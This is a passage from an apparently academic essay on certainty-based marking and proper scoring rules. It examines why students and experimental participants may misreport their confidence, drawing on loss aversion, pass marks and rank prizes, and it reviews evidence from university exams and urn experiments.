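Suppose a student is as cautious about her total mark as the earlier student was about a single question. She would accept 225 marks for certain instead of an even chance of 500 or nothing. Her utility from a total of *x* marks is then -exp(-0.0008*x*), because 0.2 divided by 250 is 0.0008. The same calculation as before gives thresholds of 66.7% and 80.1%, so she should behave almost exactly like someone maximizing her expected mark.

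It is hard to imagine a student keeping the original 0.2 for her total, because she would then prefer 3.5 marks for certain to an even chance of 200 marks or nothing. If she did keep it, her thresholds would stay at 77% and 94% on every question, since with an exponential utility function the marks she has from other questions don't affect her choice.

If students are very cautious throughout a long exam, and neither mistaken beliefs nor a pass mark can explain it, they are probably judging the questions one at a time. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a similar habit in 1979. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, lists it as the isolation effect, in which people concentrate on what differs between their options and neglect what the options share. A student's other 249 answers are the same whether she chooses level 2 or level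 3 for this one, so she may well ignore them.

### Loss aversion and probability weighting

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choices under risk, differs from the utility calculation above in two main ways. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

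Loss aversion also makes students understate their confidence. Suppose a student measures gains and losses from zero marks on each question and gives losses twice the weight of gains. Moving up to level 2 still gains her 1 mark if she is right, but the 2 marks she may lose now feel like 4, so she breaks even at 4/5, or 80% confidence. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 mark and risks 4 more, which feel like 8, so she breaks even at 8/9, or about 89%.

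This result depends on what she counts as zero. If she starts each question feeling that the full 3 marks are already hers, every outcome is either a loss or no change. All outcomes then carry the same double weight, and her thresholds return to 67% and 80%. Gardner-Medwin describes another kind of student, often found among first-time users, who sees anything below level 3 as a blow to the ego. Such a student has a reason to overstate her confidence that can't be captured by calculating marks.

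Loss aversion can also explain why people with moderate beliefs often report exactly 50% in experiments that pay quadratic scores, which ordinary risk aversion cannot. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2016) shows that loss aversion accounts for both this and the general pull towards 50%. Suppose a forecaster treats the score she is sure to get at 50% as her reference point and gives losses double weight. If she raises her report slightly above 50%, her possible gain and loss are almost equal, so the change is worthwhile only if she is more than twice as likely to be right as wrong. She therefore reports exactly 50% for any belief between 50% and 67%. Above 67% she halves the odds, so a belief of 80% (4 to 1) becomes a report of 67% (2 to 1). With a smooth utility curve, she would report at least slightly more than 50% for any belief above 50%, because the curve is almost straight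 for tiny stakes.

It is uncertain how common loss aversion is. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, measured it in three representative surveys totalling 3,000 Americans, with real money at stake. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. Earlier studies had found that 70% to 90% of people were loss averse, but mostly in laboratories and among students. Because exam-takers are students, the older figures may be more relevant here.

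Probability weighting can lead students to understate high confidence and overstate low confidence. A student who is 90% sure may treat her 10% chance of error as if it were 20%, which brings her down to the threshold between levels 2 and 3. On a question with several options, she may be only 20% sure but overstate her confidence because she treats her chance as higher. Loss aversion has the opposite effect at the low end, so prospect theory makes a clear prediction there only once someone has estimated the strength of each effect. In *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021) estimated both effects for a group of physiotherapy students and found under-reporting when the chance of success was high and over-reporting when it was low.

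Under the UCL marks, overstating low confidence would rarely change the level a student chooses. A student who is 20% sure would have to feel more than 67% sure to prefer level 2, which is unlikely. Such overstatement should be easier to find on scales with finer steps or lower thresholds.

### Skipped questions under negative marking

Negative marking poses the same problem in a simpler form, since the only cautious response is to leave a blank. NCME's *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests* (2025), a teaching module from an American organisation for educational measurement, gives the example of a student who can rule out two wrong options on each of 24 five-option questions. If she guesses among the other three, she can expect 8 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Each wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, so she gains 4 points on average.

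If she gives losses double weight, however, the 4 points she loses on those 16 wrong answers feel like 8, which cancels the 8 she gains. If she is any more loss-averse than that, she leaves all 24 questions blank and scores 4 points less than a bolder student who knows no more than she does.

In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) find, as Massengill and Shuford did, that leaving a blank never raises a student's expected score. They add that adequate instructions are very hard to write for students who are not fully rational or who have goals other than maximizing their expected score. Even advising students to answer whenever they have partial knowledge is problematic, although it generally helps. They recommend counting only right answers, because scores then depend much less on students' motives and on how well they judge their own uncertainty.

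Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that combines prospect theory and item response theory. Item response theory estimates a student's chance of answering a question correctly from her ability and the question's difficulty. In the model, students who know the scoring rule lose more than they should under any penalty, and those who are risk averse or loss averse lose the most. Heavier penalties also make the scores more spread out and a more biased measure of ability.

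These results come from assumptions about how students choose, and they concern tests where a student must either risk losing marks or leave the question blank. Under the UCL marks, a student can always answer at level 1 without risking a loss, so even a cautious student can get some credit for what she knows. But more marks are at stake at level 3, and she still misses out on some of them by being cautious.

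### Pass marks

Even a student with no aversion to risk or loss may misreport if her result depends on reaching a particular total. Suppose she has a 75% chance of being right on the last question, so that level 2 would give her the highest expected mark. If she needs three more marks to pass, she should choose level 3, which gives her a 75% chance of passing, because a right answer earns only 1 mark at level 1 and 2 at level 2. If she is exactly on the pass line, she should choose level 1, where a wrong answer loses no marks and she is sure to pass. Level 2 or 3 would give her a 25% chance of failing. Whatever her total before this question, level 1 or level 3 gives her at least as good a chance of passing as level 2.

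With more questions left, honesty is sometimes the best way to pass. Suppose she has ten left, has a 75% chance on each and uses the same level for all of them. Her chance of passing depends on how many marks she still needs:

| Marks still needed | All at level 1 | All at level 2 | All at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 78% | 53% |
| 8 | 53% | 78% | 53% |
| 20 | 0% | 6% | 24% |

Level 2 has the highest expected total in every row, 10 marks compared with 7.5 for either of the others. It also gives her the best chance of passing if she needs 8 marks. If she needs only 5, she is more likely to pass by understating her confidence, and if she needs 20, by overstating it.

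In a real exam, a student doesn't see a running total and has to guess her score. If she has only a vague idea of it, she has less reason to misreport, because gaining a mark might change whether she passes almost as easily as losing one. Students who are fairly sure that they are well below the pass mark or just above it are the most tempted to misreport. Karlsson and Lunander likewise suggest that a student with little knowledge might overstate her confidence in order to pass, and they leave the size of the effect to further research.

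A weak student who gambles at the end of an exam looks overconfident to an examiner, and a student protecting a pass looks underconfident, even though both may have judged their chances accurately.

### Prizes for rank

Ranking students against each other creates a similar incentive, except that the total a student needs depends on what the others do. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people who forecast one event, with a single prize for the better score. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. Reporting 91% lowers her expected quadratic score by only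 about 0.01 but makes her four times as likely to win.

In this example she knows what her rival will report. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed the more general case of forecasters who care about both their own score and beating someone else, and found that they should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Well-calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports literally, although a reader who knows about the competition can correct for the exaggeration.

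Some people exploit this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Witkowski and colleagues quote him explaining that he modelled the other entrants' submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

When Karlsson and Lunander tested their scheme at Örebro, they rewarded students by rank. The best fifth of the class earned five extra points towards the final exam, the next fifth four, and so on down to one point for the weakest fifth. Evenly spaced rewards distort incentives less than a single prize does, since a student in the middle can move down as easily as up. But a student who expects to finish in the bottom fifth can gamble without risking a smaller reward, and one who is comfortably in the top fifth has no reason to gamble. Any students who overstated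 their confidence might therefore have been honestly overconfident or responding to the competition.

### Remedies proposed in theory

Rewarding people with lottery tickets instead of marks or money can remove the effect of risk attitude. Sandroni and Shmaya describe an expert who will receive one of two sums of money, with a proper scoring rule determining her chance of getting the larger one. Because there are only two possible rewards, she does best by maximizing that chance, however much she dislikes risk.

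The UCL marks are easy to convert by adding 6 to each and treating the result as the number of tickets, out of nine, that a student holds in a draw for a prize:

| Level | Tickets if right | Tickets if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |

A student who is 85% sure has a 76% overall chance of winning at level 1, 82% at level 2 and 85% at level 3. The risk-averse student from the start of this section would choose level 2 if she were playing for marks, but here she should choose level 3.

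Rewarding students with lottery tickets requires a scoring rule with a limited range. The logarithmic rule would need a cap on its penalties, because a student can't hold a negative number of tickets. The student must also combine her doubt about the answer and the luck of the draw into one overall chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues note that she need not maximise expected utility as long as she prefers a higher chance of winning. If she combines the two, distorted probability weights don't matter either, because she still sees the larger chance as larger. The hardest requirement to meet in an exam is that she must care only about the prize. Few universities would let a draw decide who gets a degree, so the method is better suited to paid experiments.

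Lotteries can also restore honesty when people compete for one prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest needs some randomness for honesty always to be strictly the best strategy. They build on Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), in which each forecaster is paid according to how far her score is above or below the average of the others' scores. With two people, such a lottery can give each a chance of winning equal to 50% plus half the difference found by subtracting the other person's quadratic score from her own. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% then has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she claims 95%.

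But the winner is now chosen almost at random. Witkowski and colleagues deal with this by holding a separate draw for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Exam questions may not meet this condition. The UCL exams, for example, have groups of five questions on related topics, and a student who learned that she had one wrong might well doubt her answer to the next.

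Another approach is to correct people's misreports afterwards. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, proposed a correction for risk attitude and probability weighting, and Offerman and colleagues later extended it to a wide range of theories of choice. The researcher first asks each person to report on events with known probabilities, such as the roll of a die. If someone reports 70% when the known chance is 80%, the researcher treats a later report of 70% as a belief of 80%.

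The researcher needs an extra session with similar stakes, and has to assume that people respond to uncertainty about their own knowledge as they do to uncertainty about dice. The correction also works only if different beliefs lead to different reports. If a loss-averse person says 50% whenever her belief is between 50% and 67%, the researcher can't recover her exact belief. The method corrects the researcher's data but doesn't restore the marks a cautious student lost. If an examiner used the corrected reports to set marks, students would have a reason to misreport in the extra session too.

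Offerman and Palley instead change the payments in advance to allow for loss aversion. Under the UCL scheme, an examiner who thought students gave losses double weight could halve the deductions to 0, 1 and 3 marks. For such students, the thresholds would return to 67% and 80%. For a student who is not loss averse, they would fall to 50% and 67%, so she should claim level 3 when she is only 70% sure. A single adjustment therefore works only if students are about equally loss averse, and the surveys by Chapman and colleagues suggest that adults in general are not.

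## What exam records show about students' confidence reports

Students sitting a real exam may misreport their confidence because they fear losing marks, want to protect a pass or have misjudged what they know. Published records from UCL, Hasselt University in Belgium and Örebro University in Sweden show how closely students' reported confidence matched their results. Students at UCL were mostly well calibrated, with some leaning towards caution. The Belgian and Swedish results seem to conflict, since one group apparently understated high confidence and the other overstated it.

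### Medical exams at UCL

In 2006, Gardner-Medwin analysed 17 UCL exams, each taken by more than 300 first- or second-year medical students. The students had already practised on the computer system and taken trial tests with detailed feedback. Each confidence level earns the most marks within a certain range of accuracy, and the ranges are divided at 67% and 80%. An examiner can work out the share of a student's answers that were right at each level and check whether it falls within that level's range. Most students were within the right range at every level.

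If a student's accuracy at a confidence level fell outside the range for that level, Gardner-Medwin re-marked those answers as if she had chosen the level that matched her accuracy. These corrections could only raise a score, and they averaged 1.2%. Corrections for overconfidence exceeded 2% in 3.1% of papers, and corrections for underconfidence exceeded 2% in 18%. In an exam with 250 questions, 2% is about 13 marks. A student could lose that many by getting 90% right on 26 answers at level 2, because level 3 would have earned her an average of half a mark more per answer.

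Underconfident papers therefore outnumbered overconfident ones by almost six to one. This suggests students were cautious, but the ratio is only a rough guide, partly because luck affects how many answers are right. Suppose a student correctly judges that she has a 75% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and chooses level 2 for all of them. About one time in five, her share of right answers will fall below 67% or rise above 80%, and the examiner will correct her confidence reports even though they were accurate.

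The ranges for levels 1 and 3 are also so wide that large errors can go unnoticed. If a student's chances of being right are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, she can use level 3 for every answer above 60% and still get 80% of those answers right. The average UCL student got about 77% of all answers right, so many level 3 answers were probably close to certain and could have made up for rash ones. A well-prepared student who picks a level carelessly is more likely to go too low than too high, since level 3 is the right choice for much of what she knows. Both effects make underconfidence easier to detect than overconfidence.

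### How correcting the marks changes the incentive

Gardner-Medwin conceded that the corrections were perhaps generous, but defended them on the grounds that no student could then blame a fail on poor calibration. Weak students could gain by identifying their reliable answers, but would not lose by failing to do so.

This protection removes the reason to report the right level. Suppose a student gives 100 answers at the same level and gets 76 right. Her answers would earn 76 marks at level 1, 104 at level 2 and 84 at level 3. With the correction, she gets 104 whichever level she chose.

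The corrected scheme still rewards her for separating her reliable answers from her doubtful ones, but not for being honest about how sure she is. Suppose she gets 38 of 40 reliable answers right (95%) and 28 of 40 doubtful ones (70%). If she puts the reliable answers at level 3 and the doubtful ones at level 2, she earns 134 marks. If she puts all 80 at level 3, she earns 114, and the correction doesn't help because 82.5% of them are right and level 3 is already the best level for that accuracy. But if she puts the reliable answers at level 1 and the doubtful ones at level 3, the examiner moves each group to the level that suits its accuracy, and she earns 134 marks again.

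Re-marking can even reward a false report. Suppose a student uses level 3 for only one answer, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, she keeps the 3 marks. If it is wrong, she has no right answers at level 3, so the examiner re-marks that level as level 1 and she loses nothing. On average, she earns 1.5 marks from the answer instead of the 0.5 she would earn by reporting honestly. She can't do this often, because each further answer at level 3 makes it more likely that the level will contain both right and wrong answers.

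These incentives matter only if students know about the correction before the exam. An examiner who keeps it secret preserves the original incentive, but then students don't know how their exam will be marked. Announcing the correction would also weaken Gardner-Medwin's argument that underconfident students should learn to correct themselves, because their underconfidence would no longer lower their exam marks.

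### Voluntary exercises and exams

Gardner-Medwin also describes a comparison of 331 UCL students' answers in voluntary exercises during the course, where nothing was at stake, and in end-of-year exams. The students had answered an average of 1,005 true/false questions each in the exercises and 500 in the exams. At all three levels, the share of right answers differed between exercises and exams by far more than chance would explain. Gardner-Medwin attributes this to greater risk aversion in exams, where students used level 3 more cautiously.

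If students were more cautious in such long exams because of the stakes, they may have judged each possible 6-mark loss on its own or worried about the pass mark.

Apart from the difference in stakes, students also took the exams at the end of the year, when they had presumably revised. Suppose a student chooses level 3 only when she thinks her answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. She might get 87% of her level 3 answers right in the autumn and 95% after revising, because she is now almost certain of more of them. Her results would look more cautious even though she had used the same rule all year.

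In the exercises, students also saw the result after each answer, and some worked in groups. Gardner-Medwin noticed that one person often decided a group's confidence level, until the others realised that thinking a little worked better than following a forceful personality. The comparison therefore supports the idea that students report more cautiously when marks count, but it can't show how much of the difference the stakes caused.

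### Physiotherapy exams at Hasselt

Wu and colleagues studied 334 first-year physiotherapy students who took six multiple-choice exams with certainty-based marking. They first estimated how likely each student was to answer each question correctly, then examined which confidence level the student chose.

They estimated those chances with item response theory. According to Karlsson and Lunander, they used the Rasch model, which puts students' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Her chance is 73% if her ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. Because each student answers many questions and many students answer each question, researchers can estimate both ability and difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

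Wu and colleagues then used prospect theory to explain the confidence levels students chose. If a level earns marks even for a wrong answer, their model treats those marks as certain and applies probability weighting only to the extra marks for being right. The researchers looked for the attitudes to risk and loss that best explained students' choices.

The result depends partly on the marks. Lumbeeck (2025), in *Certainty-Based Marking*, a master's thesis at Hasselt, describes exams there that use a scale developed by Leclercq and colleagues. Smart Uliege's *Feedback : Epreuve SMART* (2019), a sample feedback sheet from the University of Liège, sets out a scale with six levels. Its top three levels produce exactly the expected marks that Wu and colleagues quote, so the physiotherapy students probably used this scale or one very like it:

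| Level | Stated chance of being right | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Break-even point for moving up to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0-25% | 13 | 4 | |
| 1 | 25-50% | 16 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 50-70% | 17 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 70-85% | 18 | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | 85-95% | 19 | -6 | 86% |
| 5 | 95-100% | 20 | -20 | 93% |

The break-even points rise from level to level, so the scheme is proper, but they don't quite match the percentages given to students. Wu and colleagues note that a student with exactly a 95% chance expects 18 marks at the top level and 17.75 at the one below, when the two should be equal. They attribute such discrepancies to rounding and to the designers' wish to keep the largest penalty no bigger than the largest reward.

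Students under-reported their confidence when their chances of success were high, which Wu and colleagues attributed to risk aversion and loss aversion. They over-reported it when their chances were low, which the researchers attributed to risk seeking.

The marks in the table make both results plausible. Only levels 4 and 5 can take marks away, so a student who measures losses from zero sees no risk at the lower levels. If she gives losses double weight, the chance of being right at which she breaks even by moving up rises from 86% to 92% for level 4, and from 93% to 97% for level 5. With a 90% chance of being right, she would stay at level 3.

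A student with a 20% chance of being right expects 5.8 marks at level 0 and 5.6 at level 1. If she treats her chance as 30%, level 1 looks better to her.

A simpler explanation for some of the overstatement on hard questions is that students misjudge their chances. On a question with four options, a student must believe that the option she thinks most likely has at least a 25% chance of being right. But a misleading question may lead most students to the same wrong answer, so that their real chance is only 10%. An honest student will then overstate her chance even if she isn't seeking risk. Because the model starts from her real chance, her wrong belief may appear in the results as an attitude to risk.

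The estimated chance is also an average over questions of similar difficulty. Suppose the model gives a student an 80% chance on each of ten questions. She may be certain of seven answers and have a one-in-three chance on each of the others. If she is honest, she will choose level 5 seven times and level 1 three times. Her stated chances average 80%, as they should, but none of her ten choices is the best level for an 80% chance. Differences between a student's choices and the model's estimates on individual questions therefore don't prove that she misreported.

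### A statistics test at Örebro

Karlsson and Lunander tested their continuous scale on 126 students, 90% of those registered for a course in basic statistics. The students had two hours to answer 20 questions with four options each. A teacher first spent 15 minutes explaining the scheme and handed out a table with the penalty for every percentage from 25% to 100%. The teacher also told students they could expect the highest score by reporting their true chance of being right. Each student's rank in the class decided how many bonus points they took into the final exam.

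Overall, students' confidence was close to their results. The median student's average stated confidence was about 1 percentage point above her share of right answers. The middle half of the class ranged from 8 points too low to 12 points too high. The most underconfident student was 28 points too low, and the most overconfident was 49 points too high.

An average like this can conceal errors that cancel out, so Karlsson and Lunander estimated a curve for each student showing how her chance of being right changed with the confidence she stated. They worked with odds:

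ln(odds of being right) = *a* + *b* × ln(stated odds)

For a perfectly calibrated student, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *a* is 0 but *b* is 0.5, her confidence rises and falls with her accuracy, but by too much, and her real odds are the square root of the odds she states. When she says 90%, her stated odds are 9 to 1 but her real odds are only 3 to 1, so she is right 75% of the time. When she says 30%, she is right about 40% of the time.

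The typical student at Örebro was right less often than they claimed when they stated high confidence, and more often when they stated low confidence. Karlsson and Lunander noted that this pattern disagreed with both prospect theory and the results from Hasselt.

Individual curves varied widely at every level of confidence, but each was based on at most 20 answers, and with so few answers a student can easily look badly calibrated. The student on the Liège feedback sheet, for instance, gave eight answers at the top level and got seven right. That single mistake put the student at 88%, below the 95% that the level requires.

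Karlsson and Lunander also used the curves to estimate how many points each student lost through poor calibration. They replaced her stated confidence with the chance given by her own curve and re-marked the test. The median student would have gained 1.08 points, and a quarter of the class would have gained 0.32 or less. One student would have gained almost 42 points, in a test with a maximum score of 20. These estimates are probably a little too high, because part of the apparent gain is luck. As with the UCL corrections, the researchers used the same answers to find the best reports and to score them.

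When Karlsson and Lunander split the results by sex, men's typical curve was closer to perfect calibration, and women overstated their chances more than men did at high confidence. The median man lost 0.95 points through poor calibration and the median woman 1.24. Men also scored higher on the test, with a median of 5.8 points compared with 3.4 for women. The researchers caution that this difference in scores, which they did not adjust for, may explain the difference in calibration.

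Their other results make that explanation believable. Students who knew more tended to lose less through poor calibration, although the link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.33). The scale also starts at 25%, so a student who knows little can overstate her confidence by a lot but can barely understate it.

### Could the stakes explain the conflict?

Karlsson and Lunander suggest the difference between Örebro and Hasselt may come from how the results counted. The Hasselt exams had a pass mark, while Örebro students earned at least one bonus point no matter how badly they did and could earn more by beating their classmates.

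Wu and colleagues found that students at Hasselt understated their confidence on questions they were likely to get right and overstated it on hard ones. General caution caused by higher stakes would explain the understatement but not the overstatement.

A pass mark could explain both the overstatement when students' chance of being right is low and the understatement when it is high. Students well below the pass mark have reason to gamble by overstating their confidence, while those just above it have reason to play safe by understating theirs. Because weak students have a low chance on most questions and stronger students a high one, combining their records could produce both patterns. Researchers could test this by comparing students near the pass mark with those far above it, who have less reason to change their reports in either direction.

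But the stakes explain the results at Örebro less well. Competition for bonus points might have tempted some students to claim too much, which fits the overstatement at high levels of confidence. It gave them no obvious reason to claim too little at low levels, because a student who wanted to gamble would have raised her low reports as well.

Differences between the groups of students could matter too. Lumbeeck combined questionnaires from 316 first-year students at Hasselt with two exam measures: how accurately they assessed themselves and whether they tended to over- or underestimate their knowledge. Medical students did better on both than students of economics or rehabilitation sciences. Students from the academic track of secondary school also did better than those from a track that combines academic and vocational preparation.

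Practice alone doesn't seem to explain these results. Both the medical and the economics students had taken several exams with certainty-based marking, yet the economics students judged themselves no more accurately than the rehabilitation students, who had taken one. The results give some reason not to expect UCL's medical students, Hasselt's physiotherapists and Örebro's statistics class to be equally well calibrated. But a group that judges its knowledge less accurately could be overconfident or underconfident, so differences in accuracy don't explain why the two patterns are opposite.

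### How random error can produce both patterns

The contradiction may come from the way the researchers sorted the answers. Wu and colleagues started from a student's chance of being right and looked at how confident she said she was, while Karlsson and Lunander started from her stated confidence and looked at how often she was right. If confidence reports contain random error, the two methods can give opposite impressions of the same answers. The psychologists Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out this effect in 1994.

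Suppose a student answers 300 questions. She has a 90% chance of being right on 100 of them, a 60% chance on another 100 and a 30% chance on the rest. She can report only 90%, 60% or 30%. She tries to be honest, but her judgement is unsteady and she sometimes picks the wrong figure. Her reports might look like this:

| Real chance | Answers reported as 90% | Answers reported as 60% | Answers reported as 30% | Average report |
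|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 60% | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60% |
| 30% | 10 | 30 | 60 | 45% |
| Share right | 75% | 60% | 45% | |

If we read across the rows, as at Hasselt, she seems to understate her confidence on easy questions and overstate it on hard ones. She reports an average of 75% when her real chance is 90%, and 45% when it is 30%. If we read down the columns, as at Örebro, she seems overconfident when she reports high confidence and underconfident when she reports low confidence, because 75% of the answers she reports as 90% are right, as are 45% of those she reports as 30%.

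Her average report over all 300 questions is 60%, which is also her share of right answers, so she doesn't claim too much or too little overall. Neither fear of losses nor a wish to gamble affects her reports. The columns come out this way because she mistakenly rated some of the 90% answers too high and some of the 30% answers too low. This is regression to the mean, in which results that follow an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme because the measurement was partly luck.

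The pattern in the rows also depends on the limits of the scale. On her best questions, the student can err only by going too low, because 90% is the highest figure she can choose. If the scale extended further at both ends and her errors cancelled out at every real chance of being right, the rows would show no bias, but the columns would still make her look overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom. Random error is therefore a more secure explanation for Örebro than for Hasselt.

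At Hasselt, students near the top or bottom of the scale did have less room to err in one direction. The researchers also had to estimate each student's chances from her answers, and errors in those estimates could exaggerate the pattern. But a model of how people choose can include random errors of its own, and if it describes them correctly, its estimates of attitudes to risk may still be right.

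Researchers could test the explanation by sorting both sets of records the other way. If students at Hasselt held back for fear of losing marks, those who claimed a 70% to 85% chance should have been right more often than that. If the pattern came mainly from random error, students who claimed very high confidence should have been right less often than they said, as at Örebro. Until someone makes that comparison, the two studies don't show that Belgian and Swedish students behaved in opposite ways.

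### Why the records cannot show whether students were honest

Even a perfect measurement of calibration would not show why a student's reports were wrong. Imagine three UCL students with identical exam papers, who choose level 2 for a set of answers and get 90% of them right. One thought her chance was 75%. Another knew it was 90% but feared losing 6 marks. The third also knew this but wanted to protect a pass. The first student was honest but mistaken, while the other two judged their answers accurately and understated their confidence.

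Researchers can explain such exam papers only by assuming something about what students believed. Karlsson and Lunander treat a student's report as a good guide to her belief, so they call the marks she loses a measure of her self-awareness. Wu and colleagues start from her estimated chance of being right, so they interpret a report that differs from it as a sign of her attitude to risk. The Örebro method would classify all three students above as lacking self-awareness, and the Hasselt method would classify them all as cautious, but each would be wrong about at least one of them.

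A change in the stakes can provide better evidence, because a student's belief about an answer shouldn't depend on what she stands to lose. If she reports less confidence in the same answer when it counts towards her degree, she is probably responding to the stakes. UCL's comparison of exercises and exams comes closest to this test, since the same students used the same marking scheme in both. But the questions, the timing and the amount of revision also changed, so the students' actual confidence may have changed too. To separate belief from strategy, researchers need to change only the rewards, or give people questions where they already know their chance of being right.

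## What controlled experiments show about honest reporting

In an experiment, researchers can tell people their chance of being right before asking how confident they are. Suppose a computer picks a red or a blue urn, and a participant learns that it picks the red one 8 times in 10. She has nothing to remember or work out, so if she believes that figure and wants to be honest, she reports 80% confidence in red. If she reports 65%, poor self-knowledge can't be the reason, as it could be in an exam. The researchers can then change how they pay participants, keep the urns the same and see whether the reports change.

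In controlled experiments, people often misreport their confidence even under rules designed to make honesty the best strategy. In several experiments, they did so more often once they knew exactly how the rule determined their reward.

### Measuring misreports with known chances

Offerman and colleagues used events with known probabilities to measure how far each person misreports, then corrected that person's reports about events with unknown probabilities. Participants gave percentage judgments on matters such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861, an example from their instructions (*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions of "A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians"*). The experiment showed that the correction is feasible.

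The researcher can apply the correction without knowing why a participant misreports. Fear of losing, a preference for safe payments or a misunderstanding of the rule might each lead her to report 70% for a known chance of 80%, and the correction would be the same. But her misreports must be consistent. If she reports 70% for a known chance of 80% and then 85% the next time, the researcher has to ask her many more questions to find her usual error.

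Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, point out that such corrections also assume people hold exact beliefs. They used known chances to test a payment rule itself.

### Larger payments and outside stakes

Paying people more can discourage honest reporting if they are risk averse. Suppose a participant knows that the red urn has an 80% chance and is paid by a quadratic score with a maximum of $1. If she is as cautious about each dollar as the student in the earlier example was about each mark, her best report is 78%. If the maximum rises to $10, her best report falls to 67%, because she stands to lose much more if the urn is blue and a lower report reduces that loss.

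An outside stake can also distort her report. If she will also receive $5 when the urn is red, her best report under the $1 rule falls from 78% to 59%. She already gains if the urn is red, so she lowers her report to earn a little more if it is blue. Letting her place a side bet on the blue urn creates a further problem, because her best report and her best bet then depend on each other.

Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, studied all three situations with theory and an experiment. Their theory covers every proper scoring rule and every risk-averse person. They found that people's reports were distorted in complex ways, and they doubted that proper scoring rules can recover true beliefs in general economic settings.

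Their analysis matters for exams because a student always has a stake in her own answer. Under the UCL scheme, a right answer earns at least 1 mark at any certainty level, and choosing a lower level limits her loss if she is wrong. In a long exam, she needs that protection only if she judges each question separately or worries about a pass mark.

### Paying with a chance of a prize

If risk aversion were the only problem, paying people with a chance at a prize should solve it. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposed a simple way to do this. A computer draws a random number, and the participant wins the prize if her error is smaller than that number.

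Suppose she reports 80% for red and the rule uses squared errors. If the urn is red, her squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, so a random number between 0 and 1 beats it 96% of the time. If the urn is blue, her squared error is 0.64 and she wins 36% of the time. When red has an 80% chance, her possible reports give her these chances of winning:

| Report for red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
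|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Hossain and Okui found in an experiment that their lottery rule brought participants' reports closer to the true probability than quadratic payments did. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) explain in *Replication* that each participant used both rules and reported on events with objective probabilities. The improvement does not rule out many false reports under the lottery rule.

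The table suggests why people might misreport under this rule. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. Red is four times as likely, so the overall chance falls, but only by 1 point. Someone who looks only at the middle two columns could easily think the change is worthwhile.

### Does it help to explain the payment?

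Danz and colleagues tested whether people report more honestly when they can see these numbers. Undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh completed ten rounds with two urns. In each round, they learned the chance that the computer had picked the red urn (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and reported it on a scale from 0% to 100%. They then saw two balls drawn from the urn, one at a time, and gave a new report after each. Two of their 30 reports counted for payment, each with a prize of $8. Sessions averaged 71 minutes across the groups, and participants earned about $20, including $8 for turning up.

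The researchers told every group that the most accurate report gave the largest chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned:

| Information about the payment | Participants | False reports when the chance was 50% | False reports at other chances | Reports moved towards 50% at other chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty pays | 60 | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| Honesty pays, with a description of the draw | 60 | 20% | 28% | 11% |
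| Description and chances of winning for each report | 60 | 25% | 53% | 28% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 59 | 22% | 40% | 17% |

A report counted as false if it differed at all from the known chance, but the false reports in the third group were off by about 17 percentage points on average. Just 15% of that group reported the known chance correctly in all ten rounds, compared with half of the group who were told only that honest reporting was in their best interest.

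One participant explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of winning the money whichever urn the computer had picked. Another believed that this would earn the most, although an honest report of 80% would have given an 84% chance.

The third group's false reports more often moved towards 50% than towards the nearer end of the scale, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The comparison between groups gives much clearer evidence. People who saw the chances of winning moved their reports towards 50% almost five times as often as people who heard only that honesty pays.

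A fifth group of 60 started with no numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned them. The share of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. The group's instructions stayed the same throughout, so the increase supports the view that knowing about the payments changed their behaviour.

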